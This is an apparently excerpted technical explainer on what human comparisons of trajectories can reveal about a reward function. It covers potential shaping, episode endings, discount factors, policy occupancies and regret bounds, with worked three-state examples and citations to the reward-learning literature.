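Shaping normally changes rewards on transitions. It can be expressed as a change to a reward on states only if it adds the same amount for everything that can follow a given state. In the two-sequence environment, this requires only that B and C have equal potentials. In the three-state example at horizon 2, A may be followed by A, by B or by the end of the episode, so A and B must both have potential 0. B may be followed by C or by the end, so C must also have potential 0, and no such shaping remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar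 condition for learning from demonstrations, but it uses the expected potential of the next state, so the condition depends on transition probabilities.

### The end of the episode

In an endless episode with γ below 1, the end term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero because a potential on finitely many states is bounded. Only −Φ(s0) remains, and since it depends only on the starting state, it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

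In a finite episode the end term remains, and it depends on what the agent does. In the three-state example, let B have a potential of 8 and let A and C have potentials of 0. Going from A to B then adds 4 to the reward, and going from B to C subtracts 8. The subtraction comes one step later and has half the weight, so the two cancel in ABC. But AAB ends before the subtraction, so its return rises by 0.25 × 8 = 2, from −0.25 to 1.75. Going at once is no longer the best policy. An agent that cannot take the step number into account now does best by going with a probability of about 0.64, because this gives it some chance of reaching B just as the episode ends.

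*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that designers of reinforcement-learning systems run into this problem because they often split training into finite episodes. The usual remedy, from Grześ (2017), sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a version that uses the ordinary potential at every step except the last. In the example, going to B would then earn an extra 4 at the first step and nothing at the second. This restores the best policy, but it makes the reward depend on the step.

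The end term also affects what comparisons can identify. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.9 that comparisons of endless trajectories determine a reward on transitions up to potential shaping with the same potential k in every starting state and any change to transitions that no episode reaches. The shaping lowers every return by k. Lang and colleagues refer to this theorem in their finite-horizon model, where comparisons still determine returns up to a constant, but the theorem no longer correctly describes which rewards remain possible.

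For example, the potential of 8 in B changes no return when episodes never end, so comparisons can't detect it. At horizon 2, it raises the return of AAB above that of ABC, so people's choices would reveal it. More generally, if episodes in the three-state example never end, four transitions between states are reachable, and comparisons leave three numbers in their rewards undetermined. At horizon 2, three transitions are reachable, and comparisons leave only the constant undetermined.

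Skalse and colleagues cut a trajectory at a state s and attach different continuations. They show that the two rewards' returns differ by the same amount for every continuation from s, and this amount defines the potential of s. With a fixed horizon, an episode that reaches s early has a longer continuation than one that reaches it late, so the proof must also let the potential depend on the step. The argument then gives potentials Φ_t(s) that are zero at the end of the episode and equal in all starting states. If rewards may depend on the step, all the resulting changes are undetectable. If rewards may not depend on the step, the only undetectable changes are those for which γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s) is the same at every step where the transition can occur, and there may be very few of these.

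In long episodes with strong discounting, this extra information is hard to recover in practice. If potentials range from 0 to 10 and γ is 0.5, the end term can change the difference between two returns by up to 2.5 at horizon 2 but by less than 0.01 at horizon 10. With β = 1, a difference of 0.01 changes a choice probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting a change that small would take well over 100,000 comparisons of the same pair. With γ = 0.99, the end term can still be as large as 3.7 after 100 steps.

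### Rewards on states, actions or transitions

Rewards on transitions leave more room for ambiguity than simpler rewards because, besides potential shaping, they allow what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. This is any change to the rewards that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. For example, if an action leads to B or C with probability 1/2 each, raising the reward for arriving in B by 10 and lowering the reward for arriving in C by 10 leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. Rewards on impossible transitions can change arbitrarily because they have no weight in the expected reward.

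Whether redistribution causes ambiguity depends on the type of feedback. Redistribution does not change the Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following some policy, so a learner that knew every Q-value could not detect it. A learner can detect it from comparisons of trajectories when episodes reach the transitions involved, because people see which state came next. In the example, the gap between a trajectory that reaches B and one that reaches C changes by 20 before discounting. The reverse is often true of potential shaping, which changes Q-values but may leave comparisons the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources with complementary ambiguities like these always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone.

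Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that in a fixed environment one can replace a reward on transitions with its average for each state and action. This does not change how policies score, but it can make predictions of people's comparisons wrong. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability, and the rewards for arriving in B and C are +10 and −10. The average is 0, so a model that used only the average would predict that people are indifferent between the two arrivals.

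The table shows which changes each type of reward allows, before any feedback rules some of them out.

| Reward depends on | Numbers to learn with three states and two actions | Redistribution | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 3 | None | Only if the addition depends on the state alone |
| State and action | 6 | None | Any potential, if the action determines the next state |
| State, action and next state | 18 | Yes | Any potential |

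In their appendix on other types of reward, Skalse and colleagues explain that redistribution is impossible if the reward cannot depend on the next state. The Q-function then determines the reward. If the reward depends on the state alone, the values of the states under any known policy also determine it. For example, if episodes never end and the agent always goes, the values of A, B and C are 1.5, 3 and 8. Subtracting half the next state's value from each state's value gives the rewards 0, −1 and 4.

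Potential shaping rarely disappears entirely. When episodes are endless and there are no terminal states, a potential equal to k everywhere adds the same constant, (γ − 1)k, to every reward. With γ = 0.5 and k = −2, every reward rises by 1. Adding a constant to every reward, which can never be detected from comparisons in this setting, is therefore a form of potential shaping.

Restricting the reward to states reduces the ambiguity only by assuming that the person's reward depends on nothing but the state. Suppose a person in the three-state example does not mind being in B but dislikes the act of going there, with a penalty of 0.5 each time. Every sequence has the same return as it would with a reward of −1 in B, because the penalty comes one step earlier and so has twice the weight. A learner that considers only rewards on states will find a unique reward that fits perfectly but misidentifies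 what the person dislikes. The error makes no difference until the agent is in an environment where it can reach B some other way. Skalse and colleagues note that a designer who wants a richer reward can always add states to hold the missing information, but that a learner may have no data about those states.

### Comparing fragments of different lengths

People can resolve much of this ambiguity by comparing pieces of trajectories instead of whole episodes. In the two-sequence environment, comparing A alone with B alone would be enough. The gap between them is 1 if the rewards are 0, −1 and 4, but 4 if the rewards are 1, −3 and 2.

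For rewards on transitions, comparisons with the empty fragment determine more than the additive constant. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues shows that Boltzmann comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, if the learner knows β. These comparisons detect potential shaping because people compare each transition with zero on its own instead of as part of a total. Since fragments can start anywhere, the result includes transitions that no episode reaches, and only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined.

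Rewards on states lack this zero point, but comparing fragments of different lengths serves the same purpose. The fragment BC has a return of R(B) + 0.5 × R(C), which exceeds the return of B by 0.5 × R(C). With β = 1, people in the three-state example prefer BC to B with probability 0.881, so the returns differ by 2 and the reward for C is 4. They prefer AB to A with probability 0.378, which gives −1 for B, and they are indifferent between AA and A, which gives 0 for A. These comparisons also determine the additive constant, because adding 1 to every reward raises the returns of longer fragments more than those of shorter ones.

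These results require people to judge a longer clip by adding up its rewards, so that they prefer more of a good thing and less of a bad one. It's doubtful that raters do this, and it's unclear what it would mean to prefer a clip to no clip. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on very flexible comparisons, and leave open what happens if fragments have a minimum or maximum length. For rewards on states, one can answer this case by case by building a return matrix with a row for each permitted fragment. If all fragments have the same length, the rows have equal sums and the comparisons again cannot determine the constant.

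The result also depends on the noise in people's choices. With error-free choices, comparisons of fragments may reveal the ratios between rewards or little more than their order. Skalse and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a single state has two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is worth as much as taking the first twice, and a person's indifference between these fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In the second, one state with a positive reward leads to another with a reward of zero, where the agent stays forever. Any positive reward for the first state then fits all the choices. Knox and colleagues construct environments in which error-free comparisons of all segments one step long, or all segments two steps long, fit a reward whose best policy conflicts with the best policy under the true reward.

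## The discount factor and the length of episodes

A person's discount factor is part of what they want, because it determines how large a penalty they will accept now for a reward later. In the three-state example at horizon 2, AAA has a return of 0 and ABC has a return of −γ + 4γ², so going to C is best only if γ is above 0.25. Two people who agree that the rewards are 0, −1 and 4 will still want the agent to behave differently if one has γ = 0.5 and the other γ = 0.2.

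Most theorems on identifiability nevertheless take γ as known. Knox and colleagues, who treat both the reward and γ as unknown, remark that Skalse and colleagues assume a value for γ without discussing it further. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* also fixes γ before stating what can be inferred about the reward from behaviour. Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices over time, and they often assume a discount factor in advance, according to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

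### Guessing γ at horizon 2

Suppose the learner knows from comparisons that the returns of AAA, AAB and ABC are 0, −0.25 and 0.5, but does not know that γ is 0.5. It can set R(A) to 0, since comparisons leave a constant free anyway, and then guess a discount factor g. The return of AAB requires g²R(B) = −0.25, and the return of ABC requires gR(B) + g²R(C) = 0.5. Solving these gives

R(B) = −0.25/g² and R(C) = (0.5 + 0.25/g)/g²

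Every positive guess for γ produces rewards that fit the comparisons perfectly, because the comparisons give only two differences in return and the learner has three unknowns, two rewards and γ.

| Guess g | R(B) | R(C) | Going is best if the agent plans with a discount factor above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −4 | 24 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 (true value) | −1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

A wrong guess of the discount factor does no harm if the agent plans with the same guess in the same environment, because all the returns are then correct. It can do harm if the agent plans with a different discount factor from the one used to fit the reward. With the rewards fitted using g = 1 and a planning discount of 0.3, ABC has a return of −0.075 + 0.0675 = −0.0075, so the agent would stay in A. With the true rewards and the same planning discount, ABC has a return of −0.3 + 0.36 = 0.06, so the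 agent should leave A.

This mismatch can easily arise in practice. Reward learning methods often sum the rewards in a clip without discounting, and Knox and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning works well only with discount factors lower than the task's true one. They expect this weakness to be temporary, and chose simple tasks for their own experiments to avoid it.

### What one more step reveals

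At horizon 3 the possible sequences are AAAA, AAAB, AABC and ABCC, with returns of 0, −0.125, 0.25 and 1. Writing out the returns and subtracting gives

G(ABCC) − G(AABC) = γ(R(B) − R(A)) + γ²(R(C) − R(B))

G(AABC) − G(AAAB) = γ²(R(B) − R(A)) + γ³(R(C) − R(B))

In both lines, the agent leaves A one step earlier in the first sequence than in the second. This replaces an A with a B and, at the next step, a B with a C. The replacements in the second line happen one step later than those in the first. Since each state has the same reward at every step, the later replacements are worth exactly γ times as much:

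G(AABC) − G(AAAB) = γ × (G(ABCC) − G(AABC))

The two gaps are 0.375 and 0.75, so γ = 0.5. The learner does not need to know β, because β is a factor in the log-odds of both comparisons and cancels in their ratio.

Earlier, when γ was known, the same relation was a test of whether any reward on states could explain people's choices. At horizon 3, it cannot both provide that test and determine γ. At horizon 4 there are five sequences, and the successive gaps between those that leave A are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875. The ratio of the second gap to the first gives γ = 0.5, and the ratio of the third to the second checks that value.

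The method fails if the return does not depend on when the agent leaves A. If C were worth 1 instead of 4, all three sequences that leave A would have a return of −0.125. Both gaps would be zero, so every guess would fit again. The method also fails in any environment where each state can occur at only one step. The learner can then multiply the reward of every state that occurs at step t by (γ/g)^t, which exactly compensates for a wrong guess g at any horizon.

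Even when the method works, it needs a lot of data. With β = 1 and 1,000 comparisons of each of the two pairs, the estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to reliably distinguish γ = 0.5 from γ = 0.4.

### Short segments

Knox and colleagues point out that comparisons of segments one step long, which are usual in work on language models, carry no information about γ. The only reward in such a segment has a weight of γ⁰ = 1. In the three-state example, comparing single states would show that the rewards are 0, −1 and 4 up to a constant, but not whether the agent should go. Comparing whole episodes at horizon 2 would show that the agent should go, but not what the rewards are.

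Slightly longer segments can be enough to determine the discount factor. Suppose people compare the two-state clips AA, AB, BC and CC, cut from longer episodes, and the learner infers returns of 0, −0.5, 1 and 6 from their comparisons. The return of AA implies R(A) = 0. If the discount factor is g, the returns of AB and CC then require R(B) = −0.5/g and R(C) = 6/(1 + g). Substituting these into the return of BC gives 10g² − 3g − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is g = 0.5.

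Other rewards can give two valid solutions. If the rewards were 0, 0.8 and 1.8 with γ = 0.5, these clips would have the same returns as with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.5 and γ = 0.8. The learner would need longer clips to choose between the two solutions.

Knox and colleagues prove that their regret-based model avoids the problem with one-step segments. A person who judges a single action by how far it falls short of the best one already takes the discounted future into account, so the comparisons determine the best policies even if the learner does not know γ. The proof assumes that people can tell which behaviour is best.

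### Inferring γ from behaviour

Economists have studied how to infer rewards and the discount factor together from people's choices of action, rather than from their comparisons of sequences. Abbring and Daljord (2018) explain in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, for any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some rewards fit the choices perfectly. Researchers therefore usually pick a plausible value such as 0.95, or assume a particular formula for the rewards that makes the discount factor identifiable.

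Abbring and Daljord study the more natural assumption that an action has the same immediate reward in two situations with different futures. One of their examples is an American drug insurance plan in which patients paid 25% of their costs until their yearly total reached $2,510, and then paid the full price until it reached $5,726. Buying a given drug should have the same immediate reward for a patient at two different totals below $2,510. If patients near that threshold already buy less towards the end of the year, they must care about later costs. Like the constant rewards in the horizon-3 calculation, this assumption holds the immediate reward fixed while the future varies.

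This assumption narrows down the discount factor but does not always determine it. If the data meet a mild condition, only finitely many values can fit, excluding those very close to 1. In one three-state example, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit. People may respond to a change in the future because they care a little about a large difference or a lot about a small one, and we can't always tell which from their choices. If the effect of today's choice on the state disappears once the person has taken a default action ρ times in a row, at most ρ discount factors fit. When ρ is 1, the discount factor is unique.

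Data from several people who share a reward but discount differently can also help, and Cao and colleagues show that two such people can be enough if their discount factors are known. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the harder case of unknown discount factors. In a small simulated task with two experts, they tried every pair of discount factors on a grid with steps of 0.01. For every pair, they found a reward that fitted the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards gave large errors on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, in this task and two others. These tests used the experts' exact action probabilities, so they do not show how much data a learner would need.

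### Episodes of different lengths

If episodes can end early, adding a constant to every reward, which is otherwise harmless, can change the best policy. Suppose an agent can leave a maze in two steps or wander until a limit of ten steps, with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. Leaving gives a return of −2 and wandering gives −10, so the agent should leave. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1 per step. Leaving then gives 2 and wandering gives 10, so the best policy is to avoid the exit.

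Knox and colleagues point out that comparing segments of equal length cannot distinguish these two rewards, because the constant adds the same amount to both segments. Comparing the two complete episodes would, since one is longer. In their small grid worlds, learning under the standard return-based model performed extremely badly with both simulated and human preferences unless they corrected for this problem.

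*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes two tasks that test for this error. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that learns negative rewards everywhere will always end the episode early, so it appears to succeed in the second task but fails completely in the first.

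Giving every episode the same length removes the problem, because adding a constant to every reward then shifts all returns equally. In the maze, an agent that leaves after two steps would spend the remaining eight in a "finished" state with a reward of 0 per step. Adding 2 to every reward, including the reward in the finished state, gives a return of 2 + 16 = 18 for leaving and 10 for wandering, so leaving is still better by 8.

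The learner must still find out what the finished state is worth relative to the others, so people need to compare some clips that include it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proposes fixing the finished state's reward at zero and letting the agent remain there forever. A clip with one step in the maze and one in the finished state then has a total reward of −1 if each maze step gives −1, and +1 if each gives +1. A clip with two maze steps has a total of −2 or +2, so people's choices between the two clips show whether the reward for a maze step is negative or positive.

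Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason. In standard simulated robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent with positive learned rewards would therefore learn to stay upright to keep collecting them, even if no human had expressed a preference about falling. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about, so that it could learn the goal only from human feedback.

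### When γ can equal 1

A fixed horizon also allows γ to be 1. At horizon 2, the returns in the three-state example would then be 0, −1 and 3. If γ were 1 and episodes never ended, an agent that went at once would collect 4 at every step from step 2 onwards, and one that waited 100 steps would do so from step 102. Both returns would be infinite, so they would not show which agent did better.

One way around this is to compare two endless futures by subtracting one discounted return from the other before taking the limit as γ rises towards 1, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) do in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. In the three-state example, the return from going at once exceeds the return from going one step later by −γ(1 − γ) + 4γ², which approaches 4, the value of spending one more step in C and one fewer in A. If the two futures have different average rewards per step, the difference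 grows without bound, but its sign still shows which is better. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the difference unchanged because neither future ends.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Weighting rewards by powers of a single γ assumes that each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Much research in the behavioural sciences suggests that people discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward at step t a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k.

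*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. After the purchase, exercising and enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person now prefers to go home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every case, a result that goes back to Strotz in 1955.

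Comparisons can reveal preference reversals in a rater who discounts hyperbolically. Such a rater would usually prefer buying and exercising to buying and going home when shown whole episodes. If they saw only what happens after the purchase, and counted time from the start of the clip, they would usually prefer going home. No combination of rewards and a positive γ can explain both preferences, because removing the shared first step divides the difference between the two returns by γ, which cannot change its sign.

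Longer episodes can expose the wrong form of discounting even without a reversal. The table shows the return gaps at horizon 4 in the three-state example for two people who both have rewards of 0, −1 and 4.

| Gap in return | Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ABCCC minus AABCC | 0.75 | 1.167 |
| AABCC minus AAABC | 0.375 | 0.917 |
| AAABC minus AAAAB | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Ratios of successive gaps | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.79 and 0.82 |

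The unequal ratios in the last column rule out exponential discounting. At horizon 3 there would be only one ratio, and a learner that assumed exponential discounting would fit the hyperbolic person's choices perfectly with γ = 0.79 and rewards of about 0, −0.52 and 2.03. The form of discounting affects the rewards that the learner derives from the inferred returns, but not the returns themselves.

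Another popular model adds present bias, which multiplies every reward after the current step by an extra factor b. Whole episodes in the three-state example cannot reveal b because they all begin in A, so b scales every gap equally and has the same effect as changing the size of the rewards. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (manuscript 2020, online 2025), Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov extend the assumption of equal immediate rewards to this model. The assumption usually identifies both b and the ordinary discount factor in principle, but in practice the data give a precise estimate of their product and much less precise estimates of each one. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for reversals directly, for example by asking whether people will pay to restrict their own future choices.

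Learning from behaviour is harder still, because people whose preferences change over time may differ in how they act on them. Skalse and Abate describe a resolute agent, who buys a gym membership and exercises as planned; a naive agent, who buys it planning to exercise but then doesn't; and a sophisticated agent, who foresees not exercising and so doesn't buy it. With exponential discounting, all three would act the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward up to modified forms of potential shaping.

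This ambiguity matters when the learner plans with different discounting from the person it observed. Suppose the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step ahead. Then, in almost any environment where actions affect the next state, every reward function has an alternative that explains the person's behaviour equally well but leads the learner to a different policy. For example, if the person discounts by 0.5, adding the shaping term 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves their behaviour unchanged. For a learner that discounts by 0.9, the same term equals 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which doesn't affect its optimal policy, plus a bonus of (0.5 − 0.9)Φ(s′) for arriving in s′. If Φ(s′) = −100, the bonus is 40, and a negative enough Φ(s′) can make any reachable state attractive to the learner.

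A person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and a learner with γ = 0.5 give the same weight to a reward one step ahead, so this result does not apply to them. A second theorem covers such pairs, but it guarantees a problem only in some environments with longer episodes.

The proofs require every episode to end within a limited number of steps whatever the agent does, partly because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have an infinite sum. This condition excludes environments where the agent can return to an earlier state, such as the three-state example, unless the state also records the step number. Skalse and Abate leave open exactly how much can be inferred from a resolute agent's behaviour, because such an agent may act differently in the same state at different times.

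## Scoring a policy by the sequences it produces

Rewards affect the policy score J only through the average return of the sequences a policy produces. Averaging discards information, so a learner can score every policy correctly without determining every return. Averaging also creates a problem when data are limited, because the learner has the most information about the sequences in its training data, but a policy optimised for the learned reward may produce very different ones.

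### From returns to visits

J is an average of returns, and each return is a sum of rewards on states. Collecting the terms that belong to each state gives

J(π) = sum over states s of d^π(s) × R(s)

d^π(s) = sum over steps t of γ^t × (probability that s_t = s under π)

The occupancy d^π(s) is the expected discounted number of visits the policy makes to s. It equals the average of the entries for s in the return matrix Γ, weighted by the policy's probability of each sequence.

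Suppose that in the three-state example the agent leaves A with probability q at each step.

| State | Chance at step 0 | Chance at step 1 | Chance at step 2 | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 − q | (1 − q)² | 1 + 0.5(1 − q) + 0.25(1 − q)² |
| B | 0 | q | q(1 − q) | 0.5q + 0.25q(1 − q) |
| C | 0 | 0 | q | 0.25q |

Multiplying the occupancies by the rewards 0, −1 and 4 and adding gives

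J = 0.5q − 0.25q(1 − q)

The term 0.5q is the return of ABC times its probability, and the other term is the same product for AAB. At q = 0.5 the score is 0.1875, the value found earlier for the coin-toss policy. The score rises steadily from there to 0.5 at q = 1.

J is linear in the rewards and in the occupancies, but not in q. For endless episodes, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this linearity to turn the search for the best policy into a linear program. The occupancies of all policies (counted there for each state-action pair) form a convex polytope whose corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. In an endless version of the three-state example, the occupancies of A, B and C are 2/(1 + q), q/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q). They lie on a straight line between (2, 0, 0) for always staying and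 (1, 0.5, 0.5) for always going. An agent that goes with probability 1/3 at each step has the same occupancies as one that tosses a coin at the start and then always stays or always goes.

At horizon 2 this equivalence fails. The same coin toss would give B an occupancy of 0.25 and C an occupancy of 0.125. A policy that ignores the step number needs q = 0.5 to match C's occupancy, but that gives B an occupancy of 0.3125. Such a policy also cannot always produce AAB, because its probability of doing so, q(1 − q), is at most 1/4. This limit does not reduce the best achievable score under the true rewards, because AAB is the worst sequence. If AAB had a return of 1.75, as in the earlier example of potential shaping, the best score for a policy that ignores the step number would be about 0.72 instead of 1.75.

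Putting the step number into the state removes this restriction. The agent can then stay at step 0 and go at step 1, and it can produce any mixture of the three sequences by choosing the two probabilities separately. But this also lets the rewards vary by step, and comparisons then cannot determine them all. A modeller can avoid this problem by letting the policy depend on the step while keeping the reward of A, B or C the same at every step.

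Occupancies are enough to compute J only because the return is a sum over states. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows a reward defined on a whole trajectory. Scoring a policy then requires the probability of every trajectory, and the best policy may have to depend on the entire history.

### What the policy score leaves out

Suppose that each episode starts in A and lasts one step. The agent can stay in A or take a gamble that leads to B or C with probability 1/2 each. With γ = 0.5, gambling scores

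R(A) + 0.5 × (R(B) + R(C))/2

A policy's score depends only on the average of the rewards for B and C, as with the redistribution described earlier, so rewards of −1 and 4 give every policy the same score as 1.5 and 1.5.

Comparisons do distinguish these two cases. With β = 1, people prefer AC to AB with probability 0.924 if the rewards are −1 and 4, and with probability 0.5 if both are 1.5. They provide information that the agent does not need, at least while the odds of the gamble stay the same. (If people saw only part of the state, their comparisons would score policies by how good the sequences looked, which could favour the wrong policy.)

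### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse and colleagues' test of sufficiency, introduced earlier, compares the ambiguity of a data source with the ambiguity that a use of the reward can tolerate. A data source is sufficient if all rewards that would generate the same data also lead to the same result in use. In the gambling example, comparisons distinguish the rewards 0, −1, 4 from the rewards 0, 1.5, 1.5, but the two sets of rewards give the same policy scores, so comparisons are more than sufficient for scoring policies.

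Returns determine policy scores, scores determine the ranking of policies, and the ranking determines the best policy. Reward functions that agree on one of these quantities also agree on everything computed from it, so each quantity leaves at least as much open about the reward function as the one before. If a quantity has lost information that a use requires, nothing computed from that quantity can restore it. Skalse and colleagues use this to rule out whole families of methods.

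The data can be too ambiguous when people have several objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* lets raters answer that two trajectories are incomparable because the objectives conflict. In its model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum and standard deviation of the differences between the trajectories on each objective. With three objectives, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and standard deviation. Rotating the three rewards can turn the first set of differences into the second without changing the probability of any answer. But one trajectory is at least as good on every objective in the first set, and worse on one objective in the second. Even unlimited data of this kind would therefore not always show whether a trajectory is at least as good on every objective.

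### Keeping the best policy and keeping the ranking

A learner that only needs the best policy can tolerate a great deal. For endless episodes, Skalse and colleagues describe every change to the reward that leaves the set of optimal policies the same. One chooses any number Ψ(s) for each state, which becomes the new value of being in s and acting optimally. The new reward R₂ must then satisfy

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

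for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a was already optimal in s. The left side is the value of taking a once and acting optimally afterwards, so the condition gives the best actions the value Ψ(s) and all other actions less.

The simplest choice is Ψ(s) = 0 for every state. The expected new reward is then 0 for every optimal action and below 0 for every other action. In the three-state example, the agent could receive −1 for staying in A and 0 for everything else. A penalty of a millionth or a million would work equally well. This reward leads to the right policy but does not encode that C is good and B is bad.

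Such a reward is adequate only if training finds the optimum. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often doesn't, so it may be safer to preserve the ranking of all policies. The table shows how this can matter at horizon 2 if the learned reward for B is +1 instead of −1 and the agent can use the step number.

| Policy | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 0.5 | 1.5 |
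| Stay throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one step, then go | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Going at once is the best policy under both the true reward and the learned reward. But if training never finds that policy, the learned reward favours waiting one step, which is the worst of the three policies under the true reward.

Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when episodes are endless, two rewards rank all policies in the same way if and only if potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other. The next table compares this ambiguity with that of other quantities, for endless episodes with rewards on transitions.

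| What the learner knows | Changes to the reward that remain possible, among reachable transitions |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories, with β known | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| The ranking of all policies | Any potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| The set of optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving change |

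The last two rows coincide when the same extra reward F is added to every possible reward R. Jenner and colleagues prove that if adding F never changes the set of optimal policies, whatever R is, then it never changes the ranking of policies either. If R is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal, and they remain so after F is added only if F gives every policy the same score. Adding F to any other reward therefore changes every policy's score by the same amount, which preserves the ranking. A designer who knows R has more choices for F, because F only has to preserve the optimal policies for that one reward.

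### Errors in the learned returns

With finite data, the learned return Ĝ will differ from the true return G. Suppose the difference is at most ε for every possible sequence, and write Ĵ for the policy score under Ĝ. Since a policy's score is an average of returns, Ĵ(π) and J(π) also differ by at most ε for every policy π. Let π* be the best policy under the true returns and π̂ the best under the learned ones. The regret of π̂, its shortfall in true score, is

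J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are each at most ε. The middle one is at most 0 because π̂ has the highest learned score. Regret is therefore at most 2ε, twice the largest error in return. Adding a constant to all learned returns does not change the choice of policy, so we can measure ε after adding the constant that makes it smallest.

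The factor of 2 covers cases where the learner undervalues the best sequence and overvalues another. If it undervalues ABC by 0.3 and overvalues AAA by 0.3, their learned returns are 0.2 and 0.3. The agent stays in A and loses 0.5, close to the bound of 0.6.

Occupancies give a more detailed bound. Regret is at most the sum, over all states, of the error in the learned reward multiplied by the difference in occupancy between π̂ and π*. Even a large error adds nothing to the bound if both policies visit the state equally often, while an error in a state that only π̂ visits is multiplied by π̂'s full occupancy of that state. Optimisation tends to favour policies that visit states whose learned rewards are too high.

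### Why a small average error promises little

A learner usually cannot check its error on every possible sequence. It can estimate its average error on sequences like those in its training data, but a low average error is a much weaker guarantee than a low error on every sequence. Suppose one sequence has a probability of 0.001 in the training data and the learner overvalues its return by 100. This adds only 0.1 to the average error. But if all true returns lie between 0 and 10, the overvalued sequence has by far the highest learned return, and an agent that can produce it will do so every time. In the worst case, the agent gets a true return of 0 when it could have got 10.

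The learner may have no evidence against the error. A dataset of 500 comparisons contains 1,000 sequences and has a 37% chance of missing this one. A test set drawn in the same way may well miss it too. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a test set can show only that a reward is accurate on the distribution the test data came from, and that optimising the reward changes the distribution.

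They also reject the plain distance between two lists of rewards. The rewards 0, −0.001 and 0.004 are very close to 0, 0.001 and −0.004, but they rank policies in the opposite order. The rewards 0, −1 and 4 are far from 0, −1,000 and 4,000, but they rank policies identically. The bound of 2ε still holds in the first case, because the rewards are so small that even the worst policy has a small regret in absolute terms. The agent may still choose that policy.

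Their alternative, the STARC distance, removes the differences that don't affect the ranking before it measures anything. It replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. It then divides by a measure of size to remove scale, and takes the distance between the results. One suitable representative uses the value V^π of each state under any fixed policy π:

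c(R)(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)]

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards bounds regret from above and below. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as well under the learned reward. Its loss in true score, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst true scores, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

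In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures. In a simulated robot-arm task, noise in the estimate produced a distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was 0, although the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, so researchers can use it to evaluate methods on problems where they know that reward, but a designer cannot use it to check whether a reward learned from real people is safe to optimise.

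### Coverage

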